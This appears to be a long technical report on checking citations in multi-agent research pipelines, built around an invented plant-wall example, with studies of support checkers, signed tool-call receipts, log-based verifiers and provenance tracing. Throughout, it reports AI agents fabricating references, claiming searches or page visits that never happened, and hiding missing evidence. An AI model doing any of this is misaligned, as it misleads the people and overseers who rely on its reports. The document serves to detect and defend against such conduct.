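Only about 62% of the flagged references are fabricated. If the pipeline deleted every flagged reference, it would remove about one genuine source per report. At least one of the two fabrications would still get through nearly 10% of the time (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

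The share of true alarms depends heavily on how common fabrications are. If p is the share of references that are fabricated, d the share of fabrications caught and f the share of genuine works wrongly flagged, then

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If one reference in 370 were fabricated, roughly the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, only about 8% of the same checker's alarms would be true. *HALLMARK* calculated this share for the checkers it tested, assuming that 2% of references were fabricated. Even for the best independent checker, only about one alarm in six was true.

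A "not found" result should therefore put the reference on hold. The pipeline should then try a different search, such as looking for the title in another index if the DOI failed, or ask the upstream agent where it found the work. Three alarms per report are few enough for a person to review. If nobody can find the work, the pipeline should remove the claim along with the reference, unless it finds another source for the claim.

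### Support

A live page about the right subject often doesn't contain the fact an agent cites it for. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, only one of 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4's links failed. A judge model rated 93.7% of the cited pages as relevant, but only 47.7% of the claims as supported by them. The judge model was given at most 5,000 characters of each page when rating relevance, and uncertain verdicts on claims counted as unsupported. Even if the true share of supported claims is somewhat higher, a working link is poor evidence that a claim is correct.

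People misuse real sources too. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sarol and colleagues (2024) found 39% of a sample of biomedical citations to be inaccurate. A writer may reverse a finding, apply a result from hospital patients to office workers, present a correlation as a cause, or rely on a study that has since been retracted. In each case, the claim and the source can use nearly the same words, so a search for matching words won't expose the error.

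#### Finding the passage

BibAgent checks citations in stages to avoid giving a whole paper to an expensive model. It first selects the ten paragraphs closest in meaning to the citing sentence, then narrows them to three. A small model goes through these paragraphs three sentences at a time and estimates the probability that each group implies or contradicts the claim. If either probability is above 0.9, BibAgent accepts that result. Otherwise, a larger model judges the claim several times, and BibAgent answers "undecidable" if fewer than 60% of those judgements agree.

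A checker can miss evidence if it selects too little text from the source. In the human-annotated data used in *Understanding before verifying* (2026), each claim had an average of 7.27 relevant sentences, so the paper's checker retrieves up to ten. It also matches each sentence in the model's output to a real sentence in the source, because models sometimes shorten or paraphrase sentences they are supposed to copy. Otherwise, the checker could compare the claim with the model's rewording instead of the original text.

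When a source is behind a paywall, BibAgent looks at how other papers describe it. It groups their descriptions into statements and gives each one a weight γ, based on how influential the papers behind it are. The weights add up to 1. Each statement gets a vote v of +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The total is

V = Σ vγ

A total (V) above 0.3 counts as support, and one below −0.3 means the author has misused the source. For example, if statements with a combined weight of 0.6 support the claim, others with 0.1 contradict it and the rest are neutral, V is 0.5 and the citation passes. BibAgent gives no verdict if it finds fewer than six papers to consult.

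This method is risky for fabricated references. BibAgent first tries to confirm that the source exists, but an invented paper with an index entry might pass that check. The papers citing it would then supply the votes. Nearly 400 papers cited the article that Elsevier made up as a formatting example, far more than the six that BibAgent requires. A pipeline should therefore label such a verdict "source not read".

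#### How reliable the verdicts are

In its own evaluation, BibAgent succeeded on 80 to 100% of 6,350 deliberately wrong citations when it had the full text, depending on the underlying model. On an easier subset without the full text, it succeeded on 54 to 80%, compared with 2 to 36% for the same models using web search. A case counted as a success if at least one of three attempts gave the correct verdict and explanation, whereas a pipeline normally has to act on a single attempt. Every citation in the set was wrong, so the scores don't measure how often BibAgent would reject a correct one.

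Support checks look less reliable when their verdicts are compared with those of human readers. *RefVerifier* (2026) tested a checker built from small models on eight real manuscripts. The checker found 91% of the evidence passages that people had chosen, but its verdict on a four-level scale matched theirs only 71% of the time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, and a model's verdict on whether a citation supported its claim matched theirs 75% of the time. When the verdicts differed on whether a claim was fully supported, the model's was more lenient in 85% of cases.

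In a pipeline, wrongly accepting a citation is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the bad citation goes on to the next agent with a checker's approval. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) measured wrong acceptances of numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 (36%) of the 53 claims that people could not trace to the cited evidence. All 19 were attributed to the wrong source. A strict program with fixed matching rules accepted seven of the 53.

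Combining the two methods made acceptance much more trustworthy. Of the 52 claims that both the program and the model accepted, 51 were traceable. But together they accepted only 54% of the traceable claims, so a person would have to check the rest. Adding more models may help less than adding a different method. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that model judges disagreed about whether claims were supported, and argues that a majority vote doesn't solve this because each model has its own threshold for support. The researchers recommend calibrating the judges against human-labelled examples.

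Model judges sometimes do better. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) checked whether citations in Chinese legal research reports existed, were described faithfully and applied to the point at issue. The model judge's labels agreed closely with an expert's, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That score includes labels on existence, so it doesn't measure support alone. Laws and court decisions have official texts and often numbered provisions, which may make the relevant passage easier to find.

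Another approach looks for signs of a bad citation inside the model that writes it. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, measured how strongly two Llama models drew on the supplied documents and on what they had learned in training when writing each citation number, and how the two interacted. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best detector caught 69% of unsupported citations, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were unsupported, compared with about 19% if citations were flagged at random.

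Correct citations were associated with stronger use of the model's memory, contrary to the common view that relying on memory causes the errors. The method needs access to the model's internal values, which most commercial providers don't offer, and the 3-billion-parameter model showed a partly different pattern. The method is therefore a research tool for now, and a downstream agent that receives only text couldn't use it.

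In these results, the support check is several times less reliable than the other two. CiteAudit classified about 95% of references from actual manuscripts correctly, while support checkers often disagree with people on about a quarter of their verdicts. An agent that marks a citation "supported" should therefore pass along the passage it relied on, preferably in a receipt, so that the next reader can judge whether it supports the claim.

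### The plant-wall paper under the three checks

The searcher's reference to Hallworth and Iyer fails the first check, but small changes would get it past that check. The table shows how the checks apply to that reference and three variations, all invented for illustration.

| What the searcher hands on | Existence | Match | Support | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallworth and Iyer's paper with its invented DOI | Not found | Not possible | Not possible | Hold it and search for the title. If nothing turns up, remove the paper and the 18% figure. |
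| The same paper with the DOI of a real study of classroom lighting | Found | Different work | Not needed | Treat the cited paper as not found. |
| A real study of office plants that reports an 18% fall in sick days, cited with the wrong year | Found | Same work, wrong year | Supported | Correct the year from the registry and continue. |
| A real study of office plants that measured humidity but not sick leave | Found | Same work | Not mentioned | Remove the 18% figure or find another source for it. |

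A check for existence alone would let the second and fourth references through. The fourth would also pass a match check.

The checks have to start at the first handoff, before the analyst drops the DOI and title. The support check should use the searcher's claim, not the analyst's. No study of plant walls would contain this company's possible saving of 540 days a year, so a checker that looked for that number would reject even a sound source. It should look for the 18% in the paper and then separately check that 18% of 3,000 days is 540. Deciding whether the study's offices are enough like the company's for the 18% to apply takes judgement, so a person should do it before the company spends money on the walls.

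## Receipts that show what an upstream agent retrieved

The analyst in the plant-wall pipeline can look up Hallworth and Iyer's DOI, but can't tell from the searcher's text whether the searcher opened the paper. A model can write "retrieved from the publisher's website" as easily as it can invent a DOI, and some earlier models reported results for searches that never ran. A receipt is a tamper-evident record of a tool call or retrieval and what it returned. Software outside the model writes the receipt, so the analyst can use it to check whether the searcher fetched a source and what came back.

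### Hashes and signatures

Receipts contain hashes, the same kind of fingerprint as in a lockfile, so the analyst can confirm that its copy of an article is the one the searcher opened. A hash alone does not protect against someone who can edit the receipt, because they can alter the article and enter the new hash.

A digital signature prevents this with a secret key. In the simpler kind, called an HMAC, a program hashes the record together with the key. Anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation to see whether the record has changed, but can also sign a false record. With public-key signatures, the signer keeps a private key for signing and hands out a public key that can check signatures but can't make them.

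Either kind shows that somebody with the key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still have been false when it was signed.

### Receipts from the software that runs the agent

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the model never runs a tool itself. It sends a request to the runtime, the ordinary program that connects the model to its tools, and the runtime makes the call. The runtime then writes a receipt with these fields:

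- an ID, the tool's name, and the time and length of the call
- a hash of the request and a hash of the raw output
- the number of results
- facts that fixed rules extract from the output, such as an email's sender or a price
- an HMAC signature.

The runtime stores the receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's ID, but not the key. As the model writes its answer, it tags each claim with a receipt ID and the kind of evidence behind it. The six kinds, which Basu adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, are direct tool output, inference, comparison, an outside source, an absence of results, and no evidence.

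A checking program then handles each kind of claim differently. For a claim based on direct output, it finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. For a claim based on an outside source, it checks that a tool fetched that source. For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks for a receipt with zero results. It flags any claim without evidence as unverifiable.

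If the searcher had cited an invented receipt ID for Hallworth and Iyer's paper, the look-up would have failed. But the searcher could also have cited a real receipt for a search that returned three other papers. To catch that, the runtime would need to extract the title and DOI of every search result as facts, so that the program could check whether the paper was among them.

#### What the signature covers

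Basu gives this formula for the signature:

signature = HMAC(ID | tool name | request hash | output hash | time, secret key)

The formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Changing a stored count from 0 to 3 would leave the signature valid. A reader with the raw output could still discover the change by checking the output against its hash and counting the results again, but signing every field would be simpler.

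The shared key is a bigger problem when agents belong to different organisations. To check another firm's receipts, the plant-wall company would need that firm's key. Either firm could then forge receipts, and an outsider couldn't tell which one had. Public-key signatures avoid this problem.

### How many false claims the receipts exposed

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted one of six kinds of false claim into an otherwise correct answer, with 200 cases of each kind. The other 600 were clean, and the system wrongly flagged 4% of them.

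| Inserted fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A URL the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The first figure should be 100% if the check works as Basu describes, because a made-up tool call has no receipt. Basu calls the check deterministic and doesn't explain the missing 5.8%. The most likely cause is that models included the required tags in only 85 to 92% of their answers, depending on the model. Without a tag, the program may have no receipt ID to look up and must infer from the prose that the model is claiming to have used a tool. It can catch some untagged claims this way, which would explain why the detection rate is slightly higher than the tagging rates.

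The program caught fabricated URLs by fetching each address again. Basu attributes the low rate to sites that limit automated visits or block some countries, and to pages that change. A more basic weakness is that if the searcher cites a real page it never opened, the second fetch succeeds and the citation looks sound. A complete set of receipts would expose the false claim, since none would record a visit to that page. Basu uses the second fetch for agents whose tool calls the runtime can't observe, which would usually include another company's agent.

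These rates are approximate. The six groups were the same size, so the overall rate should be their average, 87.2%, but Basu reports 91%. 94.2% of 200 cases is 188.4, so the figures may be averages over several runs or models.

Receipts can't correct a tool that returns false information. Of the answers that the system labelled "Fully Verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from the tools. If the searcher had found the phantom paper by Williamson and Piattoeva in an index, the receipt would accurately record that the index listed it, even though the paper doesn't exist.

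### Tying a claim to its source

Even a genuine receipt can mislead if an agent attaches it to the wrong claim. The searcher might open a real study of plants and humidity, get a valid receipt for it, and cite that receipt as evidence of the 18% fall in sick days. Keeping separate records of citations and tool calls doesn't solve this, because both records can be correct while the link between them is wrong.

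Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by binding four things together for each claim:

- the exact words of the claim and their position in the agent's answer
- the source passage, with its position, its hash and a quotation
- the version of the source that the agent saw, and whether the agent had permission to read it
- the execution record, an ordered list of the agent's actions up to the answer.

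The program hashes each part and then hashes the results together. In slightly simplified form,

D = hash(H_execution ‖ H_claim ‖ position ‖ H_passages ‖ H_version)

where ‖ means that the program joins the items end to end. Replacing any of the four parts changes D. To check a receipt, a program finds the claim in the saved answer and the passage in the saved source, recalculates all the hashes and compares them with the receipt.

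Hu and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of substitution, 128 of each. For instance, they moved claims, passages and whole receipts from one run to another, or swapped in a different version of a source. The check detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions and had a false rejection rate of 0.3%. Hu and colleagues don't explain the five misses, which are surprising because the program compares hashes exactly.

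When the researchers moved a claim from one receipt to another, a citation and a separate log exposed the change in 18.0% of cases. Adding a shared run number raised this to 22.7%, and the full method, with its combined hash, reached 99.2%. Removing any one check cut detection of the matching kind of tampering to between 1.6% and 6.3%, so none of the checks was redundant.

Recording which version of a source was retrieved guards against later changes to it. Without that record, an analyst who opened the current page might fail to find a passage that the searcher had quoted accurately. In a separate test with changing documents, the most careful variant of the system rejected 189 of 190 citations to outdated versions.

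#### Valid receipts for unsupported claims

A receipt can pass all these checks even though the passage doesn't support the claim. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues altered 16 valid receipts in ten ways each. Nine of the alterations damaged the record, for example by changing a quotation or the order of events, and the program rejected all 144 resulting receipts. The tenth kept the record intact but used a claim that the passage didn't support. The program accepted all 16 of these receipts because the claim shared enough words with the passage to pass a simple test of support.

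That test accepts a claim if the passage contains it word for word or contains at least half of its distinct words. Suppose the searcher claims that "plant walls cut sick days by 18%" and cites the sentence "The study did not measure whether plant walls cut sick days." Five of the claim's seven words appear in the sentence, so the claim passes.

Hu and colleagues expected this result and deliberately kept support separate from the receipt's validity. They had people label whether the passage supported the claim in 384 pairs. Treating a valid receipt as proof of support would have accepted 93.75% of the unsupported claims, while the word-overlap test accepted 32.3%. A stricter test required every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and rejected pairs with listed opposites such as "before" and "after". It accepted only 7.3% of the unsupported claims but also rejected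 14.6% of the supported ones.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, distinguishes five questions that many systems treat as one: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left evidence out. A receipt can supply the passage a checker needs to judge whether the source supports the claim, but the checker still has to read that passage.

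### Who signs the receipt

A receipt is only as reliable as the party that writes it. In Basu's design, the company that operates the agent also controls the runtime and the key, so a dishonest operator could sign receipts for searches that never happened. Hu and colleagues also assume that the recorder is honest. Their combined hash has no secret key, so anyone who could rewrite the whole record could calculate a matching hash. Somebody would have to sign the hash if receipts were to pass between companies.

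#### A separate program

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the signing key in a separate program between the agent and its tools. The tools must use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The program forwards each request, records the reply and signs the receipt with a private key that the agent and the tools can't read. If other software on the computer might steal the key file, the program needs its own user account or container.

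Maxwell's receipts also record separately whether a call ran and whether it succeeded. This matters for references because if the searcher misspells a command and the tool rejects it, the lack of results is no evidence that a paper doesn't exist.

The arrangement records only calls that pass through the program. An agent with a built-in browser or direct command-line access can fetch pages without leaving a receipt. Maxwell also doesn't protect against a tool that falsely reports what it did.

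Comparing an agent's prose with its receipts is harder than verifying the signatures. In a live test of 60 answers, Maxwell's checker caught 25 of the 26 in which the agent claimed an action the receipts didn't support, but it also wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 sound answers. A pipeline that halted at every flag would often stop for no reason, so a developer should have the agent list its receipt IDs in fixed fields instead of relying on a program to interpret its sentences.

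#### The service that the agent called

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign the receipt, because a dishonest operator can't forge receipts without the signing key. If the searcher looked up Hallworth and Iyer's DOI, the registry would sign a record that it had received the request and found nothing.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent sends a service a request and a token that contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The service carries out the request and records the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's private key, and adds the resulting receipt to a public log. The owner can later find the receipts in the log, verify their signatures, and decrypt the records.

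This works only if the service is honest. Figuera points out that a service could work with the operator to issue false receipts, and that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts at all. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and the owner would find nothing wrong with those ten.

Only the upstream agent's owner can decrypt the receipt, so a downstream agent at another company would need the owner's help to read it. The receipt also contains a hash of the article, not its text, so the analyst would still need a copy of the article to check the claim.

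Figuera says that no services had adopted the protocol in 2026 and that they had no reason to. Regulation or payment systems that require receipts might change this. In a comparison with seven other systems, Figuera credits none of them with signing by the called service. But Figuera also writes that in one of them, Signet, a tool's server signs its responses with its own key, so the idea may be closer to use than the comparison suggests.

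#### Whom the reader has to trust

| Design | Who signs | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Basu | The agent's runtime | The operator, the tools and everyone who holds the shared key |
| Hu and colleagues | Nobody; the recorder only calculates hashes | The recorder, and whoever stores the record and its hash |
| Maxwell | A separate program on the operator's side | The computer that runs it, the key's owner and the tools |
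| Figuera | The service that the agent called | The service and the list of public keys, plus the log for a complete set |

A separate signing program is probably enough within the plant-wall company, because the company operates all four agents and mainly wants to catch a model's mistakes. If it buys research from another company's agent, it has more reason to want receipts from the services themselves.

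#### Signed receipts with contradictory contents

A valid signature does not guarantee that a receipt matches the log. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) uses signed receipts to record decisions about which actions an agent may take. Each receipt copied details such as the decision and the tool's name from a log entry, but the checking program did not at first compare all of them with that entry. In tests, it accepted validly signed receipts that contradicted the entries they named. Adding five missing comparisons fixed this.

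A receipt can also lose information before anyone signs it. One of Zhou's connectors joined the separate parts of a command with spaces, so different commands could produce the same record. Those receipts concerned permissions, but a retrieval receipt could have the same fault. A search for the phrase "plant walls" might look identical in the receipt to a search for the two words separately, although the results could be very different. The receipt should contain the exact query.

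Zhou also notes that the reader has to get the signer's public key from a trusted source. If the only copy is in the receipt, a forger can sign with a new key and include the matching public key.

### Checking an answer against the execution record

Some systems give a checker the agent's full record instead of a receipt for each claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that works from the log of an agent's actions and the files the agent left behind. A model searches this material in small pieces, proposes a finding, and gives the exact location of the evidence.

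A separate step then retrieves the evidence from that place, and rejects the finding if it can't. It checks exact values mechanically and gives other findings to a model that receives only the finding and the cited text. Sauron bases its verdict only on findings that passed this check.

The checker Sauron was tested on 637 pairs of agent runs. One run in each pair contained a planted fault, such as a missing tool call or a false claim that the agent had done something. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Even with the full log, two other checkers caught only 74% and 84% of the faults and wrongly flagged 7% and 13% of the clean runs. In another experiment, removing the log lowered Sauron's F1 score of 0.96 by 0.15, more than removing any other part did.

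A pipeline could use the same method for references by requiring the searcher to cite the log entry where it opened each source. The results may not carry over fully, because the runs used only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on personal-assistant tasks, and none of the planted faults involved exchanges with subagents. Sauron's verdicts also depend on an accurate log, so signing the log would make them more reliable.

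### Passing the record to the next agent

A receipt helps the analyst only if it survives the handoff. Cao and Dou tested this with five small open models, using the five-agent chain in which each claim travelled with a record of its provenance. When the same model held all five positions, 97.0% of claims kept their original meaning to the end, compared with 62.7% when the agents passed only text. Part of the improvement may come from giving the claim its own labelled field, which makes it easier to copy.

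The models had to copy the record themselves, and depending on the stage, they kept all of it intact in 84 to 94% of outputs. If the errors at the five stages were independent, about 60% of records would get through every stage intact. A developer can avoid these losses by having ordinary code attach the record to each message, so that the model can read it without having to copy it.

Agents from different companies would also need a common receipt format, and several formats are still drafts. Maxwell's program can export receipts in one of them, AER-1, and all 50 test exports passed the draft's own checks. Figuera describes two other drafts submitted to the IETF, which sets many internet standards. Figuera also reports that in May 2026, the IETF group working on signed records for supply chains had no draft that covered agents' tool calls.

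Some software already keeps suitable records within one project. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that logs every tool call. Each log entry lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and hashes of the files that the call read and wrote. The agent doesn't write this log itself. Another agent working in the same folder could use the log to find the step that produced a file, but would still have to read the file to check a claim.

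### A sample handoff record

The table shows what the searcher could pass to the analyst for two papers, both invented for this illustration. In the example, Hallworth and Iyer's paper is the fabricated one, while Marchetti and Dahl's paper exists and the searcher has opened it.

| Field | Marchetti and Dahl | Hallworth and Iyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sick days fell by 6%. | Sick days fell by 18%. |
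| Reference | "Indoor Planting and Sick Leave in Two Call Centres" (2019), DOI 10.0000/example-208 | "Plant Walls and Staff Absence in Open-Plan Offices" (2021), DOI 10.0000/invented-417 |
| Registry look-up | Receipt 31: found, details match | No receipt |
| Retrieval | Receipt 32: full article opened | No receipt |
| Source version | Publisher's version of 4 March 2019, with a saved copy and its hash | None |
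| Passage | "Recorded sick days fell by 6% in the year after planting." (page 7) | None |
| Support | Supported, according to a checking model | Not checked |
| History | Claim written by the searcher | Claim written by the searcher |

The searcher writes the claim and reference and selects the passage. Ordinary code fills in the receipts, version, hash and history, and a separate program signs the whole record.

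Before the analyst uses the 6% figure, a program at the handoff does the following:

1. It verifies the signature with a public key that the company obtained separately.
2. It checks that both receipts belong to this job and agree with the log entries they name.
3. It hashes the saved article and compares the result with the hash in the retrieval receipt.
4. It finds the quoted passage on page 7 of the saved article.

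The analyst then reads the passage and the surrounding text to confirm that the study supports the claim. The analyst calculates that 6% of 3,000 sick days is 180 days and records this as a new claim with a link to the original claim. The writer can see that the 6% came from the paper and the 180 days from the analyst.

The program holds Hallworth and Iyer's paper because the paper has no receipts. When the paper fails the existence check, the program removes it and the 18% figure.

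If the searcher had looked up the invented DOI, the record would contain a receipt marked "not found". The program could remove the DOI at once and search for the title. The company would also learn that the searcher had ignored a failed lookup, which is a different fault from never checking.

### What receipts cost

Creating and checking receipts takes little time. Basu's checks add less than 15 milliseconds to an answer. Hu and colleagues' system takes 0.19 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.47 to check it, and each receipt is about 1.9 kilobytes. Figuera's system takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify it, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Zhou's system is slower, taking about 85 milliseconds for each action and 174 to verify a receipt, but an agent usually takes much longer than that to write an answer.

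Repeating work or judging the evidence takes more time or money. Basu's second fetch adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. In Hu and colleagues' tests, running the agent again to confirm its record took 16.9 seconds on average. Sanayei and colleagues report that checking a run for a planted fault with GPT-5.6 Sol took 30 seconds and cost $0.21 on average. At that price, checking 40 references separately would cost $8.40, although checking related claims together could cost less.

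Logs can also expose private information, such as the company's plans in the searcher's queries or personal data in saved pages. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting who can read the records, keeping only the necessary text and deciding in advance when to delete it. A hash can be sensitive too, because someone who already has a document can use its hash to confirm that the agent read it.

### When an upstream agent supplies no receipt

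A reference without a receipt may still be real. The searching agent may have recalled the paper from memory, used a tool that the signing program doesn't cover, or run on a system that doesn't produce receipts. Deleting every reference without a receipt would remove real sources, but accepting them all would let an agent avoid the check by omitting its receipts.

The safest response is to label the source "not shown to have been retrieved" and hold back the claim. Basu's system treats an answer without the required tags as ungrounded. When Sauron runs out of time or money before settling a question, it counts the requirement as unmet but adds a note that evidence is missing. The note lets a later reader tell an unsettled question from a claim that the evidence contradicts.

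An incomplete set of receipts is harder to detect. The searcher might pass on the one study that found a benefit and leave out five searches that found nothing. If the runtime numbers its receipts and includes the previous receipt's hash in each new one, gaps in the middle are obvious. Deleting the most recent receipts leaves no gap, so somebody else has to save a copy of the log's hash beforehand. In a test by Zhou with 600 entries, a hash saved after entry 400 exposed a log cut back to 350 entries but not one cut back to 550.

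If a reference has no receipt, the downstream agent has to retrieve the source itself. It runs the existence, match and support checks, and its own runtime records each step. If the source passes, the agent forwards the new receipts so the writer and the reviewer don't have to repeat the search. These receipts show when the downstream agent opened the source, but they can't show whether the searcher read it.

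## Tracing a fabricated reference and withdrawing what was built on it

Three months after the agents finished their work, an employee of the plant-wall company tries to read Hallworth and Iyer's paper and finds that it doesn't exist. By then two company reports draw on it, and an agent has saved its result in long-term memory. The employee has to search backward for the step that introduced the reference, so that the company can fix the cause and check what else that step produced. The employee also has to search forward for every claim, file and memory entry that depends on the reference.

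### A graph of the plant-wall claims

Both searches use a provenance graph, a record of which pieces of text and data went into which others. Each arrow runs from an input to something an agent made from it. In this illustration, Marchetti and Dahl's study of call centres exists, and the company's agents used it for one of the two reports.

- Hallworth and Iyer → "sick days fell by 18%" → "540 working days a year" → budget report
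- Staff records → "540 working days a year"
- "540 working days a year" → memory entry
- Hallworth and Iyer → "sick days fell by 18%" → "research links office plants to fewer sick days" → wellbeing report
- Marchetti and Dahl → "sick days fell by 6%" → "research links office plants to fewer sick days" → wellbeing report

The arrows from Hallworth and Iyer lead forward to both reports and the memory entry, but these need different treatment. The 540-day figure depends on both the 18% figure and the staff records. The claim in the wellbeing report needs support from only one of the two studies, so it can stay.

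Arrows alone don't distinguish "both" from "either". Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, adds the distinction with a support label, which lists alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient by itself:

L(540 days) = {{Hallworth and Iyer, staff records}}

L(research link) = {{Hallworth and Iyer}, {Marchetti and Dahl}}

A claim can stay after a withdrawal if at least one of its supporting sets contains nothing that was withdrawn. Removing Hallworth and Iyer leaves the 540-day figure without a complete supporting set, because it had only one. The claim about the research link can stay because its second set is unaffected.

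A graph can also contain too many arrows or too few. If an agent reads ten documents and relies on two, a graph built from its reading log will have ten arrows. *MemShift* (2026) warns that a list of what an agent read only approximates what a stored memory depends on. If an employee copies the 540-day figure into a slide, the graph will have no arrow for that copy.

### What W3C PROV records

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives different programs a common way to record such a graph. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that its three core classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents, which can be people or software responsible for an activity. Here, the 540-day claim is an entity, the calculation is an activity that used the 18% claim and the staff records, and the analyst is the agent responsible. PROV can also record that one entity derives from another and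 that an entity has become invalid.

PROV alone doesn't record enough for a withdrawal. Its core has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts", and when a claim is derived from two sources, the record doesn't show whether either alone would be enough to support it. A PROV record of the searcher's reference would look the same for a real paper as for an invented one, unless somebody added the result of a registry look-up. Developers can extend the standard, but *PROV-AGENT* finds that earlier extensions for software agents predate today's AI agents and lack concepts needed for them. PROV also describes what to record but not how to prevent tampering, which is what signed receipts are for.

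An agent that passes on only prose loses nearly all of this. The sentence "plant walls could save about 540 working days a year" doesn't show the 18%, the staff records or who did the calculation. Somebody would have to reconstruct the history by hand. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes expert evaluators who spent hours rereading a research agent's code and logs to work out how it had reached a puzzling result.

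### Searching backwards for the origin

A fabricated DOI should be easy to trace in a complete log because it is an exact string. A program can find the earliest output containing the DOI and then search that agent's inputs. If none of them contains it, the agent made it up. If a web page or search result among them does, the fabrication came from outside, as it did when ChatGPT found Williamson's phantom paper on another journal's site. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on a pipeline.

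When an agent has dropped the identifier, a checker has to trace the claim by its meaning. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) splits the final text into separate claims. For each claim, a model selects relevant sentences from the inputs to the last step and judges whether they support it. The method then repeats this for the steps that produced those inputs, working back towards the original sources. If the analyst's note supports a claim but nothing the analyst received does, the error probably began with the analyst.

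Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from book summaries and 560 from answers based on 1,479 news articles. On the book claims, a version that stopped after one unsupported verdict caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Requiring three such verdicts in a row raised the share of flagged claims that were unsupported to 75.6%, but reduced the share of unsupported claims caught to 70.8%. These scores don't measure whether VeriTrail named the right stage. VeriTrail also treats the original sources as true, so it would accept a nonexistent paper that a retrieved web page cited.

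The backward search by Hirsch and colleagues has a different weakness for this purpose. It starts with the agent that wrote the report and stops at the first fault. If that agent drops the citation to Hallworth and Iyer, the search attributes an uncited claim to it and never reaches the searcher that invented the paper. This may partly explain why the search attributed most of the errors in AI-Q to the lead agent, and all of those in the other two systems to the lead agent or the report writer. The method can also trace a sentence to the wrong passage, since people choosing the supporting passages agreed with it on only 75% of the sentences compared.

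#### How often models name the right step

Other researchers give a model the full log and ask where the run went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs, 443 of which ended in a hallucinated answer. When models read the whole log at once, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the responsible step in 41.1% of these cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read one step at a time, but used more than three times as many tokens.

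Average accuracy for three models fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. The test is probably harder than everyday use, since Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four model judges agreed. Human annotators also found it difficult, initially agreeing on the step in 77.9% of cases.

Research agents are no easier to diagnose. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, built a test of 1,000 research runs, each divided into about 12 segments. Their method, DRIFT, records where each claim first appears, what supports it and which later segments reuse it. Depending on the model, DRIFT raised accuracy in finding the first faulty segment from 10.3–15.7% to 19.9–24.1%. On the harder cases, accuracy never exceeded 12%.

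Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a marked gap between the two for every method it compared on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. A model that simply read the logs of the hand-built systems identified the right agent in 53% of cases and the right step in 19%.

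All these tests cover general errors, and none reports a separate score for fabricated references. Some also define the responsible step in a way that would exclude many fabricated references. Liu and colleagues call a step responsible if correcting it would turn a wrong final answer into a right one, but a report can reach a true conclusion from an invented paper. The larger Who&When Pro has the same limitation because, according to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted a known error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. Inserting known fabricated references would be a good way to test tracing, as long as researchers also kept the runs whose answers stayed correct.

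Until such tests exist, a company should rely on exact identifiers and a log, and use a model's diagnosis only as a lead. Once the company finds the step that introduced the fabricated reference, it should check every other reference from the same run, because an agent that invented one may have invented more.

### Searching forwards for what depends on it

Deleting the Hallworth and Iyer citation would remove the only clue to the problem and leave the 540-day figure in place. Choudhary measured a similar effect in a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts) that Claude Sonnet built from 300 cancer abstracts. Sixty-one of the 300 papers had been retracted. Most of the graph's 24,381 items were inferred from other items rather than taken directly from an abstract.

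Choudhary ran 300 searches and counted a search as contaminated if its top ten results included anything that no longer followed from the remaining papers. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches were contaminated. Deleting only the facts taken directly from retracted papers, as current systems do, reduced this to 28.0%. Following the support labels reduced it to 0.8%. Deleting every affected summary as well reduced it to 0.4%, and searches still returned 99.9% of what they should.

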